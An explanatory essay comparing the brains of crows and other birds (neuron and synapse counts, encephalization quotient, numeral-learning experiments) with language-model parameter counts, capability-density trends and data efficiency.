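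EQ also lumps together all of the body's demands on the brain, of which touch is at most one. *The pattern of brain-size change in the early evolution of cetaceans* describes the underlying assumption that a body of a given size needs a certain amount of brain for functions such as controlling its temperature, and that any brain beyond that is available for processing information. In *Animal Intelligence as Encephalization*, Jerison treated intelligence as consisting of this surplus.

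An animal's EQ doesn't always match its apparent intelligence. BrainFacts' *Does Brain Size Matter?* notes that rhesus monkeys score higher than gorillas, although their behaviour doesn't suggest that they are smarter. *A Comparative Perspective on the Cerebello-Cerebral System and Its Link to Cognition* reports the same mismatch between capuchin monkeys and gorillas. Herculano-Houzel, who co-invented the method for counting neurons in dissolved tissue, objects that brains of similar size can have very different numbers of neurons. We have a neuron count for the crow, so there is little reason to rely on weight.

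The problems with the encephalization quotient (EQ) are worse when comparing birds with mammals. Jerison's formula predicts a 7.2-gram brain for a 467-gram animal. The carrion crows in Mehlhorn and colleagues' study had brains of about 10 grams, which gives an EQ of 1.4. That is only modestly above the average mammal, but Aboitiz reports that crows and parrots have very large EQs among birds. *Reconsidering the evolution of brain, cognition, and behavior in birds and mammals* warns against fitting one curve to groups of species that are built differently, and describes two other flaws in EQ as each fatal on its own.

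van Schaik, Triki and colleagues (2021), in *A Farewell to the Encephalization Quotient*, looked for a better way to allow for the body. In the preprint, *A farewell to EQ*, they proposed comparing large and small members of the same species. These share a body plan and presumably have similar mental abilities, so any difference in their brains should show how much extra brain a larger body needs. Researchers had given up on this approach because errors in measurement made the differences look too small.

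No version of the correction works for a language model, because it has no body weight. EQ also doesn't measure how many synapses a crow has left over for thinking. If people and crows were the same shape, a 65-kilogram person would have about 27 times as much skin as a carrion crow. A person has 45 to 80 times as many synapses, so dividing by skin area would leave humans with only two or three times as many as crows, which isn't a plausible measure of the synapses available for reasoning.

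### How much of the brain handles touch and vision?

A crow's synapse count includes synapses used for vision. In Mehlhorn and colleagues' carrion crows, the hyperpallium, optic tectum, optic tract and entopallium (another early visual area) together make up about 18% of the brain's volume. This figure includes some tissue for touch, because the front of the hyperpallium processes touch and the back processes vision. It leaves out the parts of the thalamus, mesopallium and nidopallium that also process what the bird sees, so the true share for vision may well be higher.

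Touch seems to need much less. Neither group measured its areas separately, but the counts set an upper limit for the areas where touch signals first arrive in the telencephalon and the hyperpallium around them. The whole hyperpallium and all the primary sensory parts of the nidopallium together have 15% of the telencephalon's neurons and 0.6 trillion synapses, and most of that tissue handles sight and hearing. A crow's small area of skin therefore can't free up enough synapses to explain much about its tool use, unless touch also takes up a large part of the associative areas.

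### What the model's count includes

The commenter also noted that the 10 trillion parameters attributed to Mythos 5 did not include a diffusion model, the kind of program that generates images. Adding one with 12 billion parameters, the largest size Beren gave for an image model, would increase the total by only about 0.1%.

A language model's parameter count may already cover a good deal of vision. Claude models accept pictures as well as text, and other companies' models also handle sound. In a common design, a small network converts an image into lists of numbers like those that represent tokens, and the main network processes them together with the text. Most of the parameters that help the model interpret a photograph also help it interpret a sentence, so nobody can subtract a "visual part" from the total the way an anatomist can set aside the hyperpallium.

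A text-only model uses very few of its parameters for its equivalent of sense organs. A lookup table for 160,000 tokens, with 7,000 numbers for each, has 1.1 billion parameters, or 0.04% of a model with 2.8 trillion. The crow's associative areas are the closer match for a text-only model, though its training text was written by people who had already done the seeing and hearing. The crow's whole telencephalon is a better match for a model that takes in images and sound. The choice can change which count is larger, because Kimi K3.1 Pro has fewer parameters than the telencephalon has synapses, but slightly more than the associative areas have.

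## Do these counts predict what an animal or a model can do?

Bird species with more neurons in the pallium tend to be more inventive, but nobody has checked whether the same is true of synapses. A language model's parameter count is a good predictor of how many obscure facts it can recall, but a poorer predictor of how well it reasons, because newer small models keep catching up with older, larger ones. These patterns don't let us infer a crow's abilities from a model's size, because crows and models learn from very different amounts of data and practise different things.

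### A heavier brain with fewer neurons

Ostriches have the largest brains of any living bird but no reputation for solving problems, which is why Ströckens and colleagues included them in their neuron counts. If brain mass made birds clever, ostriches should outperform crows. But if cleverness depends on the number of neurons in the associative areas, an ostrich should have fewer of these neurons than a crow, even though the areas themselves, the mesopallium and nidopallium, are much heavier in the ostrich.

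The table covers both hemispheres. Its last two rows apply the finch-based estimates to both birds.

| | Carrion crow | Ostrich |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of the telencephalon | 5.0 g | 16.3 g |
| Neurons in the telencephalon | 820 million | 457 million |
| Neurons in the mesopallium and nidopallium | 544 million | 248 million |
| Synapses, at the finch's density per volume | 3.8 trillion | 12.5 trillion |
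| Synapses, at 4,700 per neuron | 3.8 trillion | 2.1 trillion |

(The text of the study gives ostriches 282 million neurons per hemisphere, but its table gives 228 million, which fits the counts for the separate regions.)

The result favours neuron number over mass as a predictor. An ostrich's telencephalon has about 28,000 neurons per milligram and a carrion crow's has 162,000, so the crow has twice as many associative neurons in less than half the tissue.

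Six species are too few to settle the question, though. Three of them are close relatives in the genus *Corvus*, so they are closer to one independent observation than to three. Crows also differ from ostriches, pigeons and chickens in many ways besides neurons. And nobody has given ostriches any cognitive tests. Ströckens and colleagues rely on a survey of 2,608 reports covering 1,018 bird species, which included no case of an ostrich doing something new. They point out that ostriches are common in zoos and on farms, where people could have noticed new behavior. But ostriches kept there are fed regularly, so they have little reason to try anything new.

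The ostrich also complicates comparisons with language models that are based on synapse counts. If ostrich tissue has the finch's synapse density, an ostrich has over three times as many synapses as a crow, or about 27,000 per neuron. If its neurons have 4,700 synapses each, it has little more than half as many as a crow. Neurons with more space around them often have longer dendrites and more synapses, so the true figure is probably in between. An ostrich could therefore have more synapses than a crow despite having fewer neurons, and it would be as reasonable a match as the crow for a model with 10 trillion parameters.

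### Other species and the elephant

*Why birds are smart* (Güntürkün, Pusch and Rose, 2024) cites a study of 111 bird species in which the number of pallial neurons best predicted complex cognition. The study measured cognition by reported innovations, such as using new foods or finding new ways to get them. With that many species, a single unusual one affects the result much less, but the data still depend on what people happened to see and write down.

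Neuron counts predict performance less well when birds are compared with mammals. A review of 28 kinds of cognitive task found that corvids and parrots perform about as well as primates. On a set of tests designed for primates, ravens matched chimpanzees and orangutans in everything except spatial skills. Yet a raven has 1.2 billion pallial neurons and a chimpanzee 7.4 billion.

Güntürkün and colleagues narrow this gap by counting only associative neurons. By that count, a crow has roughly as many as a chimpanzee has in its prefrontal cortex, the region at the front of the mammalian brain most involved in planning. The chimpanzee figure is a prediction based on other primates, which have 8% of their cortical neurons there. Güntürkün and colleagues concede that the comparison is not entirely fair, because mammals also have associative neurons elsewhere in the cortex.

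An elephant's rank among animals depends on which neurons we count. Herculano-Houzel and colleagues (2014), in *The elephant brain in numbers*, found 257 billion neurons in the brain of an African elephant, three times as many as in a human brain. About 98% of them were in the cerebellum. The cerebral cortex weighed twice as much as a human's but had only 5.6 billion neurons, a third of the human number and fewer than in a chimpanzee's cortex. The cortical count gives the more believable ranking, but if we prefer it for that reason, the ranking is weak evidence that cortical neurons are what matters.

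For Güntürkün and colleagues, the number of neurons is only part of the explanation. Birds and mammals last shared an ancestor about 324 million years ago, and the clever species in both groups have since evolved four features independently:

- a large number of associative neurons in the pallium
- an area that does the work of the prefrontal cortex, which in birds is the nidopallium caudolaterale
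- a dense supply of dopamine to the associative areas
- groups of neurons whose activity can flexibly hold information in working memory

Pigeons have a nidopallium caudolaterale, as crows do, but they need many more trials than crows to learn the same tasks and are worse at applying what they learn to new examples. The presence of that area therefore can't explain the difference between the two birds. Neuron count might, since a carrion crow has nearly nine times as many neurons in its telencephalon as a pigeon.

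### Crows that learned numerals

The Transmitter's *Number-associated neurons help crows link values to symbols* describes an example of what crows do with these neurons. Andreas Nieder's team at the University of Tübingen briefly showed two crows either a group of one to five dots or a numeral on a screen, and trained them to peck the screen that many times. Both crows learned what each numeral meant, even though the shape of a "3", unlike a group of three dots, has nothing in common with three pecks.

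Electrodes in the nidopallium caudolaterale recorded 133 neurons that responded selectively to number, and most of them responded similarly to dots and numerals. A neuron that fired most for three dots, for example, would also fire most for the numeral 3. This suggests that the cells represent quantity regardless of how it is shown. Primates have similar neurons in the prefrontal cortex, which supports the idea that the two regions have similar functions.

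The recordings come from only two birds and show only that the neurons are active during the task. Researchers would have to silence the neurons to find out whether the crows need them to perform it.

A network could link five numerals to five quantities with 25 weights, so the result doesn't depend on a crow having trillions of synapses. The crow's brain must contribute mostly to other parts of the task, such as recognising the shapes and working out from rewards what the experimenters want. Watching an animal perform a task therefore gives little idea of how large a network the task requires.

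### How small models catch up

Language models are easier to study in this respect, because researchers can give the same tests to networks of known size from different years. Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Densing Law of LLMs*, used such tests to measure what they call capability density:

density = effective parameters ÷ actual parameters

The effective number is the size that a reference model would need to get the same score. If a model with 7 billion parameters does as well as a reference model with 21 billion, its density is 3. The team calculated it in three steps:

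1. They trained small reference models with 5 million to 828 million parameters and measured their loss, which is lower when a model gives the correct answers a higher probability. They fitted the formula loss = aN^(−α) + bD^(−β), where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and the other letters are constants.
2. They fitted an S-shaped curve that converts loss into a test score. The small models mostly scored no better than guessing, so the team used larger published models for this step.
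3. For each of 29 open models, they worked backwards from the test score to the loss and from the loss to the effective size, assuming a reference model trained on 1 trillion tokens.

The tests covered general knowledge, logic, mathematics and programming. The highest density at any given time grew by about 0.7% a day, doubling roughly every 3.3 months. MiniCPM-1, released in February 2024 with 2.4 billion parameters, matched or beat the 7-billion-parameter Mistral model released four months earlier.

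At that rate, density grows about twelvefold in a year. If the trend held for the largest models, a model with 0.8 trillion parameters would match the scores of a 10-trillion-parameter model from a year earlier. The scores to expect from a new "crow-sized" model would then change every few months.

Xiao and colleagues warn that the growth rate depends on the tests and the reference models. Estimating a large model's effective size also requires a long extrapolation, since the reference models all had fewer than a billion parameters. And because the reference model always gets 1 trillion training tokens, a model trained on 15 trillion would have a higher density even if its design were no better. Some of the apparent gain per parameter therefore probably comes from training on more data.

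### Obscure facts still take up space

Li tested whether the densing law also applies to the obscure facts behind the size estimates for closed models. The test used 100 open-weight models released between September 2023 and June 2026, and a formula that separates the effect of size from that of release date:

share correct = β₀ + β₁ × log₁₀(parameters) + β₂ × months

A tenfold increase in size added 14.9 percentage points, so a doubling added about 4.5. If effective size doubled every 3.5 months, the figure Li used for the densing law, models of a fixed size should have gained 1.29 points a month. They gained 0.13, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.04 to 0.33.

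Li also compared published scores on other tests. The first row of the table covers the 93 models used for the size estimates.

| Test | Models | Monthly gain at a fixed size, in points | Variation in scores explained by size alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li's obscure facts | 93 | 0.09 | 91% |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 10 | 0.03 | 90% |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 30 | 0.58 | 71% |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge and reasoning) | 25 | 0.82 | 69% |
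| GPQA Diamond (hard science questions) | 30 | 1.99 | 52% |

Li's explanation is that facts can't be compressed the way skills can. If a museum could have opened in any of 500 years, storing the right one takes about 9 bits, however good the training. But a model that has learned long division can use the same method on any pair of numbers. Better training can make that method more compact, which leaves the model room to store other things.

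The evidence for this is fairly strong, but a small improvement in storing facts is still possible. A gain of 0.33 points a month, the top of the confidence interval, would almost double a model's effective size in a year, whereas the densing law predicts an elevenfold increase. If newer models refuse to answer more often, that could also hide some improvement. Companies have a reason to prepare their models for well-known tests, so part of the gain on GPQA Diamond may not carry over to other reasoning.

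If brains were like language models in this respect, a synapse count would be a better guide to how much a crow can remember than to how well it solves problems. The bird studies link neuron number to innovation, which seems to suggest the opposite. But they compare living species whose brains share much the same basic plan, while Li's models span almost three years of rapid improvement in training methods. Even across this mix of old and new models, size explains half the variation in GPQA Diamond scores. Size probably predicts reasoning much better among networks with similar design and training, in both birds and models.

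### Do models learn better, or are they just too small?

People disagree about what it means that models have fewer parameters than a human brain has synapses. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, told MIT Technology Review in May 2023 that the brain has 100 trillion connections and language models have a trillion at most, yet GPT-4 "knows hundreds of times more than any ...". He concluded that it might have a better learning algorithm than people do. He repeated the argument that October in CBS News' *"Godfather of Artificial Intelligence" Geoffrey Hinton on the promise* (2023).

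The Hacker News commenter who brought up Mythos 5 drew the second conclusion, that models are still too small and will get better as they grow. In 2023, TIME suggested that AI systems could reach 100 trillion connections, roughly the number in a human brain, in less than five years. The largest of the leading models with published sizes has 2.8 trillion parameters, so reaching 100 trillion by 2028 would require a model about 36 times as large.

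Neither conclusion follows from the counts alone, because they leave out how much data each system has had to learn from. Kimi K2 was trained on 15.5 trillion tokens of text, about 1,500 times as many as Beren's tireless reader would get through in 80 years. If a model was trained on 1,500 times as much text as a person has read and holds a few hundred times as much knowledge, it has learned less from each token than the person did, though it could still have stored more in each connection.

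Hinton later made a similar point in an interview on StarTalk (2026), where he described brains and models as solving slightly different problems. A person has about 100 trillion connections and lives for 2 to 3 billion seconds, so a brain needs to get as much as possible out of each experience. A large model has about 1% as many connections and thousands of times as much experience. Its training method, backpropagation, is very good at packing a lot of knowledge into few connections.

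A crow, like a person, has far more synapses than seconds of life. A crow with 4 trillion synapses that lives ten years has about 13,000 synapses for each second of its life, and a person has at least 33,000. Kimi K2, by contrast, was trained on about 15 tokens for each parameter.

Hacker News users had argued over the same distinction in replies to throwup238's estimate of the brain's size. One defended Hinton, saying that artificial networks absorb more information per neuron. Another objected that these networks need vastly more examples than people do to learn a language, but the two claims are compatible.

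### Does a brain get more data than it seems?

One objection is that animals take in a huge amount of data through their senses. *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* (2024), a speculative essay on making networks learn more like people, argues that most of this data is redundant, since one moment looks much like the next. It also notes that image models can represent a picture with a few hundred or a few thousand tokens, and that people who are blind or deaf often have normal fluid intelligence.

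If a crow is awake for twelve hours a day and sees a completely new picture worth 1,000 tokens every second, it takes in roughly 158 billion tokens' worth in ten years, about a hundredth of Kimi K2's training text. This estimate is probably high, because real scenes rarely change so completely from one second to the next.

Another objection is that evolution has already done much of the learning. The LessWrong post *A learned agent is not the same as a learning agent* replies that a human genome has only billions of base pairs, too few to specify the strengths of trillions of synapses. A typical bird genome has about a billion base pairs, or 2 billion bits, while the strengths of a crow's 4 trillion synapses could take 19 trillion bits. A crow therefore can't inherit most of its synaptic strengths individually. But it could inherit compact rules for wiring a brain and for learning, and might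 then need much less experience. Li's distinction between facts and skills applies here too, because a genome has little room for facts but could hold some very useful procedures.

### Would a larger model need less data?

The formula Xiao and colleagues fitted gives some idea of what size alone can achieve. Suppose that limited size and limited data each add 0.2 to a model's loss, and that the exponents for size and data are both 0.3, which is typical for language models.

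- With ten times the parameters and the same data, the first part halves to 0.1 and the total falls to 0.3.
- With unlimited parameters and the same data, the total can't fall below 0.2.
- With ten times the parameters, the model could reach the original 0.4 with about a quarter of the data.
- With unlimited parameters, it would still need about a tenth of the data.

Larger models therefore learn more from each training example, and based on Li's results they should also recall more obscure facts. But in this case, increasing the model's size can cut the data needed by at most a factor of ten, and the crow's experience was at least a hundred times smaller than Kimi K2's training text. If this formula holds for much larger models, size alone can't make them learn from as little data as a crow does.

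Hinton said on StarTalk that it was an open question whether the gains from making models larger and giving them more data were petering out. The gains shrink when the data run out, but some systems can generate their own data. AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's program for the board game Go, first copied expert moves and later improved by playing against itself. Hinton suggested that a language model could do something similar by reasoning from its beliefs and correcting any contradictions it finds.

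*Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* proposes that brains learn from little data because they have far more connections than they need. On this view, very large networks trained in large steps on a small, varied set of examples would memorise little but generalise well. One could test this by training models with several trillion parameters for relatively few steps. Crows have more neurons than pigeons and learn from fewer trials, which fits the idea but has many other possible explanations. The essay rates its own proposal as unlikely.

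It also lists evidence that networks already learn about as efficiently as animals in narrow comparisons. In one study, researchers raised chicks in virtual reality and compared their vision with that of a transformer. If networks do learn as efficiently on such small tasks, part of the difference in data may arise because people ask large models to learn things a crow doesn't need to know, such as the years museums opened.

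### Proving a theorem and controlling a body

Hinton's comparison also depends on what counts as knowledge. One Hacker News user objected that GPT-4 learned from text and that people judge it by the text it writes, while much of what people know is never written down. Another gave the example of a golf swing, which involves many details of movement and can go wrong in many ways.

Recent results show how uneven a model's abilities can be. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found it with Claude, Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The next day, after several independent checks, Lean's community certified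 the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

The same month, Artificial Analysis published *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), which tested how well general-purpose language models could control a simulated humanoid in ten tasks. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes. That is impressive for a system that wasn't built to control a body, but a crow has to land on branches far more reliably than that.

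The difference between these two results probably comes more from practice than from size. A crow has years of practice at moving and none at algebra. Models can learn from the vast amount of mathematics in books and papers, and a proof checker can immediately check whether an attempt works, so a model can keep practising without a teacher. Text contains much less about how to shift one's weight or recover from a stumble.

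Nobody seems to have given a crow and a language model the same test under the same conditions. The numeral task could be a starting point, but the result would depend on how the model had to answer. A current model could read a "3" and write "peck" three times without special training, whereas the two crows had to learn what the numeral meant. If the model had to control a simulated beak instead, the crow might well do better.
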